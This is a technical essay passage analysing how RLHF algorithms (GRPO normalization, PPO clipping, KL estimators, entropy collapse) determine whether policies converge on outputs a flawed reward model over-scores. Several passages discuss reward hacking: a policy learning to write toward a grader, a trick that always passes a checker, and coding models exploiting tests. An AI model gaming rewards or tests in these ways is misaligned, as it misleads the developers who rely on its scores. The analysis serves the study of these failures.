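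Turner's essay makes two claims, one about a trained system's goals and one about which policies training can find. Catastrophic Goodhart depends only on which policies training can find. A policy can come to produce many mis-scored outputs without representing reward, if training samples and reinforces those outputs. Turner's thesis could therefore be entirely correct about goals and still offer no protection against a reward model's errors.

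The claim about reach holds up well in the simplest case, where training never samples an output or anything resembling it. Training then gives the policy no useful push toward that output, however high its score would be. The red-object argument also applies to reward errors. If the errors are small on everything the policy samples, training on the proxy reward is nearly the same as training on true quality, and the enormous errors elsewhere have no effect.

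But Turner goes too far in writing that the convergence theorems don't apply "even in spirit". In the staged climb, the policy doesn't need to sample from the final region until it is already close to it. Each update reinforces only what the policy just did, yet the sequence of updates still moves the policy toward the highest scores. Huang and colleagues prove global convergence for algorithms that improve the policy only locally, though their assumptions about features and coverage may not hold for a real network. How far local reinforcement goes depends on how errors of different sizes are connected, which can't be determined from a general argument about reinforcement.

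Language models raise another difficulty, which the essay acknowledges but doesn't analyze. Turner's agent starts with no concept of reward and would have to discover it by chance. A pretrained model has been trained on text about reward models, grading and cheating on tests, so responses aimed at a grader may have substantial probability before RLHF begins.

A reply in the discussion thread *when is reward ever the optimization target* gives a counterexample to the claim about motives. A simple network trained by policy gradient to choose between two levers learns to pull the left one, which gives reward, and keeps pulling it after the reward moves to the right one. A second network is trained the same way, but it has memory and sees its past rewards, and the reward switches levers from time to time. After a switch, this network pulls the wrong lever about five times and then changes over,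 even though its weights are frozen. The training algorithm only reinforced past actions, but it produced a policy that tracks reward. Turner's description of the algorithm is therefore not enough to determine what the trained policy does.

The example works because the rewards varied during training and the network could observe them. In standard RLHF the model does not see its score while writing, so it cannot adjust in the same way. It could still learn to predict what the reward model scores highly and write accordingly. Critics of the essay have also argued that a policy guided by such predictions would get more reward than one that simply does the task, so training should favor it. That follows only if the two policies behave differently on the responses sampled during training. Where they do, prediction makes large errors easier to reach, because a policy that has learned what raises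 the score can write a response with much more of it before one appears by chance.

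## How practical algorithms change the objective being optimized

Even if sampling were no obstacle and training could run forever, the result might not be the tilted policy. The tilted policy is the point where the gradient of J is zero, but standard algorithms don't follow that gradient, and a run can only settle where its own average update is zero. GRPO divides advantages by a standard deviation. PPO and GRPO both clip updates that change a token's probability too much. Many implementations also compute the KL penalty in a way that gives it the wrong gradient.

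Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, found direct evidence that the update rule determines the policy a network learns, even when a different policy maximizes the stated objective. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer four-option prompts with a single letter, so they could read its policy directly from its outputs. The reward combined a quality score for each option with a bonus for differing from the other responses in the group. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. In a group of two, both responses earn the same bonus, so the subtraction cancels it. GRPO therefore put all the probability on the best option with groups of two, even when the bonus was large and the stated objective favored a mix. In all 12 runs for which the theory gave an exact prediction, across several algorithms, the trained policy differed from the prediction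 by a total of at most 0.018 over the four options.

Subtracting the group's mean reward is harmless when the reward depends only on the response, but GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes the objective.

### The ceiling on an outlier's advantage

For a group of G responses with rewards r₁ to r_G, GRPO computes

A_i = (r_i − mean) / (standard deviation),

where both statistics come from the group. Take a group of 8 in which seven responses score 0 and one scores R. The mean is R/8 and the population standard deviation is √7·R/8. The outlier's advantage is therefore √7, or about 2.65, and each of the others gets −1/√7, or about −0.38. R has cancelled, so the result is the same for a reward of 10 and a reward of 10 million. (Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which makes the outlier's advantage 2.47.) Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel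 Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, prove that no advantage in any group can exceed √(G−1).

In the next table, the rewards of the seven ordinary responses have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The last column shows the difference in advantage between two ordinary responses whose rewards differ by 1.

| Outlier's reward | Its advantage without division | Its advantage with division | Gap between two ordinary responses |
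|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.75 | 2.55 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 87.5 | 2.65 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 875 | 2.65 | 0.003 |
| 10 million | 8.75 million | 2.65 | 0.0000003 |

The heavy-tail theorems depend on how large the error is, and the division removes that information. The low-KL policy described earlier gains 10 in average reward because 1% of its outputs score 1,000. If each of those outputs counts for at most 2.65, the gain is below 0.03. The division also slows the class's growth under exact gradients. Starting from a base probability of 10^−9, the class takes about 380 million units of time to reach a probability of one half with normalized advantages, compared with about a million without normalization.

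Even with the ceiling on the advantage, training makes a mis-scored output more likely whenever it samples one that scores higher than the rest of its group. The policy can also still move in stages toward larger errors, because the highest-scoring response in each group gets a large advantage whether it leads by 1 or by 1,000.

The outlier also shrinks the contrast among ordinary responses, as the table's last column shows. Li, Tian and colleagues measured this on saved data, without training a model. They took 5,000 groups of 16 responses by Qwen3-4B-Base, scored by a learned reward model, and shifted one reward in each group by 16 times the overall standard deviation of the rewards. The typical group kept only 3.6% of the contrast among its other responses. With a shift of four standard deviations, it kept 14.5%. How much this matters in training depends on how common outliers are. If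 1% of responses are outliers, about 8% of groups of 8 contain at least one. If 10% are, the figure is 57%, and the policy learns little from most groups about the quality of ordinary responses.

The same division magnifies small errors. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models each reward as true utility plus noise. If the responses to a prompt are about equally good, noise accounts for most of the spread in their rewards, and the division scales it up to order one. The paper reports that removing the division improved results with dense, noisy rewards and made little difference with exact 0-or-1 rewards. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a recommender's reward is the share of people who named an item. If only one list in a group matches an item, its advantage is the same whether one of 40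 people named that item or all 40 did. One run with Llama-3.2-3B diverged after about 850 steps, with its KL divergence rising from 0.6 to 47. Another model trained normally once the researchers controlled output length, so the paper treats the divergence as a worst case.

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division as an adaptive step size. This description is fair for one prompt, a very large group and no KL penalty, because the standard deviation is then a single positive number that scales the update without changing its direction. With many prompts, the division also changes how much each prompt counts. With small groups, the standard deviation depends on which responses happen to be in the group, so the division changes the update's direction as well. Suppose one strategy always scores 1, while another scores 1,000 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. The second averages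 100, but in groups of two with one response from each, the first scores higher nine times out of ten, and training favors it.

*AlphaBet* (2026) found such a change of target when training GLM-4.5-Air to forecast events under proper scoring rules, which give the highest average reward when the stated probabilities are correct. The researchers compared runs with and without the division, keeping everything else the same. With the division, the model's probability scores got steadily worse and its forecasts became overconfident, although its top choice was right about as often as without it.

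### GRPO's stationary policy

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, worked out where GRPO settles when it combines normalized advantages with its usual KL term. They look for a stationary policy, one that is already the best response to groups sampled from itself. They ignore clipping and treat each complete response as a single choice whose probability can vary freely. Any response y that such a policy produces satisfies

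q(y) = b(y) / (1 − A(y)/β),

where A(y) is the average normalized advantage of y in groups drawn from q. The tilted policy multiplies b(y) by exp(U(y)/β) and rescales. The two formulas nearly agree when the advantage is small compared with β, and they separate as the advantage approaches β, where the GRPO factor goes to infinity. Their difference has two causes. The reward enters only through the normalized advantage, and GRPO's KL term has a different gradient from the KL divergence in J.

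Their simplest example has two possible answers and groups of two. If answer a always scores higher, its advantage is 1 when the other response is b and 0 when it is also a. Writing b(a) for a's base probability, the stationary probability is

q(a) = ½·[1 − β + √((1 − β)² + 4β·b(a))].

This is at least 1 − β for any nonzero b(a), however small. At β = 0.04, which Vojnovic and Yun give as the default in a widely used training library, the preferred answer gets at least 96% of the probability. The formula does not depend on the size of its lead. If the rewards are noisy, so that a only tends to win, the lower bound becomes 1 − β/γ, where γ is the probability that a wins minus the probability that it loses.

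The table applies this to an answer with base probability 10^−9 and compares it with the exact tilted policy at the same β.

| β | GRPO, any lead | Tilted policy, lead of 0.1 | Tilted policy, lead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 96% | 1.2×10^−8 | almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.2×10^−9 | almost 100% |
| 1 | 0.003% | 1.1×10^−9 | almost 100% |
| 10 | 1.1×10^−9 | 1.0×10^−9 | almost 100% |

At β = 10, a reward error of 1,000 dominates the tilted policy but barely changes GRPO's stationary policy. At β = 0.04, an error of 0.1 dominates GRPO's policy but barely changes the tilted one. The same formula applies to the highest-scoring response when a problem has more than two possible answers, because in a group of two, that response outscores everything except a copy of itself.

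Larger groups behave similarly. Since no advantage exceeds √(G−1), the formula limits every response to at most 1/(1 − √(G−1)/β) times its base probability, as long as β is above √(G−1). For groups of 8 and β = 10, that factor is 1.36, so the worthless class from the earlier example would stay near 10^−9, whereas the exact optimum at the same β consists almost entirely of it. But √7 is far above the values of β in common use, and at β = 0.04 the class would make up about 98.5% of the stationary policy. In the limit of very large groups, Vojnovic and Yun find that the answer with the higher reward of two has a probability of at least 1/(1 + β²), so a bad answer that is wrongly given the higher reward can stay rare only if β is large.

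GRPO runs may never settle at a stationary policy. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) compared GRPO with a method that fits an explicit target. That method's gradient fell nearly to zero once the policy had converged, but GRPO's stayed large after its error had levelled off at 12.7%. One would expect this because GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of rewards within each group, which keeps them at order one until every response in the group earns exactly the same reward.

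### Clipping

PPO and GRPO often take several gradient steps on one batch. Let ρ be a token's probability under the policy being updated, divided by its probability under the policy that generated the batch. PPO maximizes the average of

min[ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A],

where clip replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearer end of the range. A typical ε is 0.2. When the advantage is positive, raising ρ above 1.2 brings no further gain, so the token's gradient becomes zero. When the advantage is negative, the same happens below 0.8. The minimum keeps the gradient alive if the token has moved in the wrong direction, so that training can still correct it.

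If the clipping limit held exactly, a token with probability 0.0001 could reach only 0.00012 after one batch, while a token at 0.5 could reach 0.6. The rarer token would need about 47 successful updates to reach 0.5, since 1.2^47 is roughly 5,000. Each update needs a batch in which the token appears and earns a positive advantage. If training samples until the token appears once and then updates, the first appearance takes about 10,000 draws on average. Each later wait is shorter by a factor of 1.2, so the total is about 60,000 draws. A token at 10^−9 would need 110 updates and about six billion draws, compared with one billion for the first appearance. Under clipping, raising a rare token to 0.5 therefore takes about six times as many draws as sampling it once, however rare it is.

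The limit also applies to each token, not to the whole response. A 200-token response can become 1.2^200 times likelier in one update, a factor of about 7×10^15, without any token exceeding its limit. If the tokens in the earlier 200-token string, which has base probability e^(−200), are all about equally likely, clipping alone would not prevent the string from becoming the policy's usual output after about six updates. Clipping seriously hinders only outputs that depend on a few very unlikely tokens.

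Even for a single token, clipping does not strictly bound the probability ratio. As Lambert explains, it removes the token's gradient only after the ratio has passed the limit, so one large step can overshoot. Other tokens in the batch share the same network parameters, and their gradients can push a clipped token's ratio further. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) proves that this happens whenever the overall gradient points in a direction that moves the ratio further past the limit. In experiments on simulated control tasks, not language models, this condition held for 25% to 45% of samples, and the largest ratios exceeded 4 on almost every task, although the limit was 1.2. The paper also shows that bounding the ratio for the sampled action does not bound the KL divergence, because the probabilities of other actions can still fall to zero.

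Gao and colleagues used each batch for a single update, which rules out clipping because every ratio is exactly 1 when the gradient is computed. They also point out that clipping cannot move a fixed point, since a policy that has stopped changing has ratios of 1. In their simulations, clipped training with up to eight passes over each batch ended within 0.074 of the predicted policies.

Clipping does noticeably slow changes in the probability of rare tokens in language models. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou et al., 2026) gives the example of a token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. Its ratio of 100 is well outside the clipping range, although its probability has risen by only about 1 percentage point. A token that falls from 0.99 to 0.80 stays inside the range despite losing 19 percentage points. In the paper's training of Qwen3-1.7B-Base,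 most clipped tokens had probabilities below 0.15. *DAPO* (2025) similarly reports an average probability below 0.2 for tokens clipped at the upper limit, and raises that limit to 1.28, which would reduce the 47 updates to 35.

Qi and colleagues go further and replace the ratio with the absolute change in a token's probability, which lets rare tokens grow much faster. They tested this on RLHF with a learned reward model, using Gemma-2-9B-It and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Measured reward rose faster than with GRPO and ended higher. The Qwen model also won about 80% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate benchmark of response quality, so the extra reward was not simply error. The result is mildly reassuring about that reward model at that length of training. It also shows that ordinary clipping had been holding proxy reward below what the same setup could reach. (Clipping affects the randomness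 of the policy too, which is a separate matter.)

### The gradient of the KL term

The KL divergence sums over every possible response, so training estimates it from samples. Let r = b(y)/q(y). The two most common estimators are

K1 = −log r and K3 = r − 1 − log r.

Implementations apply these estimators to each token and sum the results. The average of K1 over samples from q is the KL divergence by definition. K3 has the same average, because the average of r is Σ q(y)·b(y)/q(y) = 1. K3 is also never negative and usually varies less than K1, which is why GRPO adopted it.

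An estimator can have the right average and still give the wrong gradient. Training software can use the estimate in two places. It can subtract the estimate from the reward, as a plain number, and let policy gradient do the rest. Or it can put the estimate in the loss and differentiate it directly, in which case it ignores the fact that changing q also changes which responses appear. The correct gradient of KL(q‖b) is

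Σ q(y)·log[q(y)/b(y)]·∇log q(y),

which is exactly what K1 gives in the reward.

If the K1 estimate, log q(y) − log b(y), is in the loss, differentiating it gives ∇log q(y). Averaged over samples from q, this is Σ q(y)·∇log q(y) = Σ ∇q(y), which is zero because probabilities sum to one. The penalty appears correctly in the training logs, but for any β its gradient adds noise and has no effect on average.

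If K3 is in the loss, its derivative is (1 − r)·∇log q(y). The first term again averages to zero, and the second leaves −Σ b(y)·∇log q(y), which is the gradient of KL(b‖q), the divergence in the opposite direction. The direction matters for rare outputs. Moving half of the policy's probability to a class with base probability 10^−9 gives a KL(q‖b) of about 9.7 nats, but a KL(b‖q) of only about 0.7 nats. KL(b‖q) averages over the base model's responses, nearly all of which have only become half as likely, so it would still be about 0.7 nats if the class were a million times rarer.

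Under KL(b‖q), light tails therefore no longer protect against the construction behind catastrophic Goodhart. Moving a share s of the probability to outputs with reward above a threshold raises this divergence by at most −log(1−s), however rare those outputs are. With normally distributed rewards, moving 1% of the probability to outputs with reward above 1,000 raises the average reward by 10 and KL(b‖q) by about 0.01 nats, whereas it raises KL(q‖b) by about 5,000 nats. Training would still avoid this failure, but only because no run would ever sample such outputs from the base model. Long responses complicate the comparison somewhat, because GRPO applies K3 at every token, after text that the current policy has written. The penalty then accumulates over all the positions where the policy departs from the base model, though at each position it still hardly depends on how rare the favored token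 was.

Putting K3 in the reward is worse. Its average gradient is the gradient of KL(q‖b) minus the gradient of KL(b‖q), so the second term has the wrong sign and rewards the policy for abandoning outputs that the base model produces.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) tested all four combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems. Training used a reward for correct answers, five responses per prompt, and β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1.

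| Estimator and place | What the average update follows | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | The gradient of KL(q‖b) | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Nothing | Unstable in many runs |
| K3 in the loss | The gradient of KL(b‖q), token by token | Stable |
| K3 in the reward | The gradient of KL(q‖b) − KL(b‖q) | Partial or complete collapse at every β |

K1 in the reward produced better models than K3 in the loss, the other stable version. At β = 0.05, the relative improvements were 6% for Qwen and 16% for Llama on mathematics, and 19% and 4% on science questions outside the training data. Putting K3 in both the reward and the loss restores the correct gradient on average, and this also beat K3 in the loss alone. When responses came from policies several updates old, training remained stable with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, but not without a penalty.

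These experiments show that the choice of gradient matters in practice, but they used a checker that makes few mistakes. They did not measure how close the trained models came to the tilted policy, or test what happens when the reward is wrong. With fresh samples, weaker penalties generally gave better scores, and in a further test on code reasoning, the best results came with no penalty. This is expected when the reward is accurate, so it provides little evidence about RLHF.

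Results like these have led some developers to drop the KL penalty. According to Shah and colleagues, DAPO drops it to allow more exploration and save memory. Training then no longer has a tilted policy as its target, and only its length and the responses it samples limit how far it moves the policy. Using the K1 estimator in the loss has the same effect, though developers who use it don't intend to remove the penalty.

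Several proposals from 2026 instead restore the correct gradient. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) both note that a third estimator, K2 = ½(log r)², gives the correct gradient when it is in the loss and the samples come from the current policy, even though its average is not the KL divergence. The second paper combines K3's value with K2's gradient. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) corrects the KL term for samples from an older policy, where GRPO omits a needed weight. Its full method scored up to six percentage points higher than DAPO on competition mathematics, but it also updates the reference policy during training, which weakens the penalty as described earlier.

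Vojnovic and Yun show that GRPO's stationary policy becomes the RLHF optimum if GRPO both weights the KL term by the probability ratio and stops dividing by the standard deviation. A variant called Dr. GRPO already makes the second change. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies the division as what makes GRPO's objective differ from plain average reward.

### Which changes help against heavy-tailed errors

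Dividing by the standard deviation is the only one of these changes that clearly weakens failures caused by the size of the error. It slows them at any β, but prevents them in the stationary policy only when β is larger than trainers normally use. But it makes small errors more dangerous. The bound on the advantage is also looser when trainers normalize over a whole batch instead of a group, since one outlier among 1,024 responses can have an advantage of 32.

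The failure remains with clipping because the same policies are still fixed points. Clipping delays increases in the probability of rare tokens by a modest factor, and looser clipping shortens that delay.

Common ways of handling the KL term may make the problem worse. With K3 in the loss, there is almost no penalty for outputs that are rare under the base model, so any reward advantage, not just an enormous one, is enough to justify a large move away from the base model.

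Correcting the algorithms therefore has mixed effects on safety. A correct KL gradient restores the protection that light-tailed errors are supposed to provide, but removing the division gives extreme errors their full weight again. If a developer makes both corrections and trains against a heavy-tailed reward model, the algorithm optimizes toward the tilted policy even when that policy is worthless.

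## Entropy collapse and mode collapse

A policy that has lost most of its randomness samples few new outputs, so a mis-scored output that it has not yet produced may stay out of reach for the rest of the run. Entropy measures this randomness. For a policy q it is

H(q) = −Σ q(y)·log q(y),

which is zero when q always gives the same response and log k when q divides its probability evenly among k responses. Papers on language models usually report the average entropy of the next-token distribution instead. Token entropies add up over a response, so a low average can still leave room for many different strings: 0.02 nats per token over 1,000 tokens comes to 20 nats.

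Entropy collapse is a steep fall in the policy's entropy during training. In mode collapse, the policy concentrates on one or a few kinds of output even though others would score just as well. Both are common when models train on mathematics or code using a program that scores correct answers 1 and all others 0. The loss of diversity could mean that training has missed the tilted policy, or that it has come close to it and the tilted policy itself has little diversity. Which explanation is right affects whether a rare, mis-scored output can come to dominate what the policy produces.

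### How diverse the exact optimum is

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare the probabilities of two outputs under the tilted policy. The normalizing constant cancels, which leaves

log[g(y₁)/g(y₂)] = log[b(y₁)/b(y₂)] + [U(y₁) − U(y₂)]/β.

Small differences in reward therefore have exponential effects. At β = 0.001, a common value, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring output by e^100, or about 2.7×10^43. The KL-optimal policy then puts nearly all its probability on the top-scoring output, so a better optimizer would not make the policy more diverse.

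The formula also gives the switching condition that determined when the worthless class took over in the earlier example. In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, one good output scored 0.75 and another scored 1.0 but was 1.9 nats less likely under the base model. The predicted switch is at β = 0.25/1.9, or about 0.13, and the trained policy's preference switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

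When two outputs have equal rewards, the last term vanishes and the ratio of their probabilities stays at the base model's value for every β. The optimal policy therefore doesn't add to any imbalance between them.

One of the paper's own experiments therefore fits poorly with its title. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across several values of β and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs learned to write only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the base model favored. The optimal tilted policy would have kept the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s. Unless that ratio was already extreme, these runs lost diversity that the optimal policy would have preserved.

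GX-Chen and colleagues also solve the objective with KL(b‖q) as the penalty, the direction that GRPO's usual KL term follows token by token. The optimum is β·b(y)/(Λ − U(y)), where Λ is a constant, larger than every reward, that makes the probabilities sum to 1. If a very rare class scores R more than everything else and β is below R, the class gets a share of about 1 − β/R. With β = 0.04 and R = 0.1, a class with base probability 10^−9 gets 60% of the policy. The tilted policy would give it about 10^−8.

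### The filtered model

Dymetman proves that, with a reward of 0 or 1, the tilted policy approaches the filtered model as β goes to zero. The filtered model is the base model restricted to outputs that the checker accepts, and it keeps the relative probabilities of all those outputs. Its KL divergence from the base model is −log A, where A is the base model's pass rate, so a pass rate of 10% gives 2.3 nats.

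Rare flaws in the checker do little damage to this ideal policy. Suppose the checker wrongly accepts a class of responses with base probability 10^−9, and the base model passes with correct answers 10% of the time. The filtered model then produces the wrongly accepted class about once in 100 million responses, however small β becomes. The checker gives these errors the same reward as correct answers, so both gain probability by the same factor.

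But a neural network may be unable to represent the filtered model. The difference in J between any two policies is the difference in their pass rates minus β times the difference in their KL divergences. When β is small enough, the policy with the higher pass rate has the higher J, even if it has lost nearly all its diversity.

Dymetman illustrates this with five outputs whose base probabilities are 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, where the checker accepts only the first three. The filtered model gives those three probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. One candidate policy stays close to these proportions but produces rejected outputs 7% of the time. Another puts 88% of its probability on the third output and produces rejected outputs 2% of the time. With Dymetman's numbers, the concentrated policy has the higher J when β is below about 0.064.

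A toy language model illustrates optimization under such a limit. It generates three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a checker accepts the sequence if the first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences qualify, and the base model passes about 35% of the time. The trained model chooses each token based only on the previous one, so it chooses the last token without access to the first. Dymetman computed every gradient exactly, which rules out sampling noise as a cause.

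| β | Entropy in nats | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest spread widely |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0. Training the limited model at small β ended at a total variation distance of about 0.67 from the filtered model, on a scale from 0 to 1, even though another policy in the same family was about 0.37 away.

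Limited capacity explains only part of the collapse. When Dymetman gave the model access to both earlier tokens, so that it could represent the filtered model, exact gradient training at small β still collapsed. Starting training from a solution for a moderate β largely avoided the collapse, so it depended on the path training took and was not a necessary feature of the optimum.

A small example, solvable by hand, shows how this can happen. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, a wrong answer has 0.6, each has its own logit, and there is no KL penalty. The correct answers always have equal advantages. As in coverage collapse, though, the likelier answer's logit rises faster, at first three times as fast. By the time 99% of responses are correct, the ratio between the correct answers' probabilities has grown from 3 to about 24, and it keeps growing without limit. A KL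 penalty would pull the ratio back toward 3, but its effect on the rarer answer is proportional to β and to that answer's shrinking probability, so recovery can be very slow.

### What a model can choose between

A model often cannot predict which of its attempts will succeed. Suppose it uses two strategies equally often, and they succeed 60% and 50% of the time. The filtered model keeps only the successes, so it uses the strategies in a ratio of 6 to 5. If a model can change only how often it uses each strategy, its best mix depends on their average rewards, 0.6 and 0.5. At β = 0.01, that mix favors the better strategy by e^10, or about 22,000 to 1.

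*All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) proves more generally that once the reward gap between the two best strategies is large enough relative to β, the penalized optimum puts almost all its probability on one strategy. Whether mode collapse is optimal therefore depends partly on how finely the model can separate good outputs from bad ones.

The same reasoning removes much of the filtered model's protection against a flawed checker. Suppose a model passes honestly 60% of the time and cannot do better, while a trick with base probability 10^−9 always passes. A policy that uses only the trick scores 1 − 20.7β on the penalized objective, which exceeds 0.6 when β is below about 0.019. Below that threshold, the best policy available to this model would use the trick almost always, whereas the filtered model would use it about once in 600 million responses. This is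 an inference from the formulas about the restricted optimum, which training may never find.

### How entropy falls during training

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 open models from four families with three algorithms and no KL penalty. Entropy fell by 73% in the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of training, and 76% of the eventual improvement came in the same period. They fitted performance R to entropy H with

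R = −a·e^H + b,

where a and b are constants for a given setup. On this curve, performance can never exceed b − a, its value when entropy reaches zero. They also derive a mechanism: entropy changes according to the covariance between a token's probability and its advantage. If the tokens that the policy already favors are also the ones that score well, training makes them still more likely and entropy falls.

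Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested which updates cause entropy collapse in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems and, in two of the runs, kept only tokens whose advantages had one sign. Accuracy in the table is the average over five mathematics benchmarks, which was 20.4% before training.

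| Training | Entropy afterward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% |
| One update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% |
| Only advantages of zero or more | 0.015 | 42.3% |
| Only advantages of zero or less | 0.884 | 42.7% |
| Upper clipping limit raised to 1.28 | 0.539 | 44.0% |
| Entropy bonus adjusted during training | 0.309 | 45.4% |

Tokens with positive advantages cause entropy collapse, because the policy samples likely tokens most often and reinforcing them takes probability from the alternatives. Penalizing tokens with negative advantages returns probability to the alternatives.

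The last row is also evidence against reading the curve fitted by Cui and colleagues as showing that every improvement requires a loss of entropy. Jin and colleagues held entropy near its starting value of about 0.37 by switching on a bonus whenever entropy dropped too low, and accuracy was no worse. The curve may describe only how ordinary runs behave.

Clipping also affects entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim et al., 2025) separates the effects of the two clipping limits. Both mostly affect rare tokens, because a single token usually has most of the probability. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the top token had at least 90% of the probability at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 steps. The upper limit therefore lowers entropy by keeping rare tokens from becoming more likely, while the lower limit raises it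 by keeping them from becoming less likely.

Their proof covers one small step of a simplified policy, so they also tested real updates. They copied Qwen2.5-3B and its optimizer state after the first update, then changed only the clipping in the second. Clipping at the lower limit raised entropy by about 0.0006 nats, and clipping at the upper limit reduced it by about 0.0015. These effects are tiny, but a training run has thousands of updates.

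In another test, Park and colleagues replaced the reward with random numbers. With both clipping limits at their usual setting of 0.2, entropy still fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. There was no such trend when they started from an untrained network, whose token probabilities are nearly uniform. A policy can therefore narrow toward what the base model already favored even when the reward carries no information about quality. With real rewards, entropy fell even after they removed the upper limit, so clipping is only part of the cause.

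Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a search agent's training run in which entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. Responses to the same prompt became alike and earned similar rewards, which left GRPO with little training signal. A fixed entropy bonus was either too weak to stop the fall or strong enough to make the outputs incoherent, and raising the upper clipping limit only delayed the collapse. Verma argues that the pressure on entropy varies during a run and a constant bonus cannot adjust to it, which fits with the success of the adjustable bonus that Jin and colleagues used. Verma eventually stabilized the agent with Clip-Cov, a method from Cui and colleagues that limits updates on the tokens contributing most to the covariance.

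KL penalties of the usual size don't reliably prevent this narrowing. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B until its validation score peaked, then continued with a penalty on divergence from that best checkpoint. Values of β from 0.001 to 0.1 only postponed the decline, and a β of 1 stopped both the decline and learning. It's unsurprising that small penalties fail, since dropping nine of ten equally likely ways of answering adds only log 10, or 2.3 nats, to the KL divergence. At β = 0.001, that subtracts just 0.0023 from the objective.

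### Collapse before or after discovery

The effect of entropy collapse on a mis-scored output should depend on whether training has already sampled it. Suppose the output requires three unusual token choices, each with probability 0.001, for a combined probability of 10^−9. If collapse cuts each probability to 0.0001, the combined probability falls to 10^−12. The chance of seeing the output in a million samples then drops from one in a thousand to one in a million.

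Most of the exploration therefore happens early. If a run draws 1,000 responses per step and entropy falls as fast as in the experiments by Cui and colleagues, the policy will have produced 200,000 responses by the time it loses three quarters of its entropy. That gives it an 86% chance of finding a class of responses with probability 10^−5, but only a 2% chance of finding one with probability 10^−7. Collapse would then keep the policy from finding the rarer class, which has the larger errors when reward error is heavy-tailed.

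This protection works only if the policy narrows toward outputs unlike the mis-scored ones. In the staged climb described earlier, training moves toward outputs with moderate errors, and narrowing onto that region makes larger errors more likely at first. If the policy then collapses onto a single string there, it stops sampling the nearby outputs that would lead to larger errors. It keeps repeating one moderate error and never reaches the extreme one that dominates the tilted policy.

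Once a run has found a mis-scored output, the same mechanism reinforces it. The output has a positive advantage, so each time it appears, training raises its probability and lowers that of the alternatives. When ordinary outputs make up only 0.1% of the policy's samples, fewer than 1% of groups of eight contain one, and in those groups the ordinary output gets a negative advantage.

A more random policy trained on the same reward would also shift toward the bad output, so low entropy doesn't cause the shift. Collapse matters most if developers notice the error and correct the reward partway through training. More than 99% of the groups would still contain only the bad output, leaving little contrast from which to learn a replacement.

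Experiments support parts of this argument. Entropy does fall early, and narrow behavior can persist. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trained research agents that read text and images, reports that after a premature collapse, further updates brought little improvement and the agents repeated a narrow set of behaviors. The remedy was to return to a checkpoint from before the collapse and resume training with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) finds that rare solutions tend to appear where entropy is high, although this is only a correlation.

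Applying this to mis-scored outputs is an inference. The closest evidence comes from *SimHack* (2026), which studies coding models that learn to exploit their tests. *SimHack* defines the onset of reward hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses hack, and reports that the same starting model can follow very different paths under different training recipes. Changing the training problems or their order delayed the onset. This shows that the path matters, but not that entropy collapse is the reason, because recipes can differ in many other ways. A direct test would plant a mis-scored output with a known base probability, then force entropy to collapse before the output first appears in some runs and after it appears in others. No published experiment appears to have done this.

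### What happens when training preserves exploration

If early collapse keeps a run away from the tilted policy, preventing the collapse should bring the run closer to that policy, including any bad outputs it favors. This applies most clearly to methods that change the training path but not the target, such as Dymetman's method of starting from a moderate β.

An entropy bonus changes the target as well. Adding α·H(q) to the penalized objective, with H measured over whole responses, makes the optimum proportional to

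b(y)^(β/(α+β)) · exp[U(y)/(α+β)].

The bonus weakens the effect of the reward, but it also flattens the base model's probabilities. This flattening favors kinds of output that include very many individually unlikely strings, such as incoherent text. A large enough bonus therefore makes incoherent text optimal even when it earns no extra reward, which matches the incoherence Verma saw. A modest bonus could help a policy find mis-scored outputs while weakening its preference for them once it finds them.

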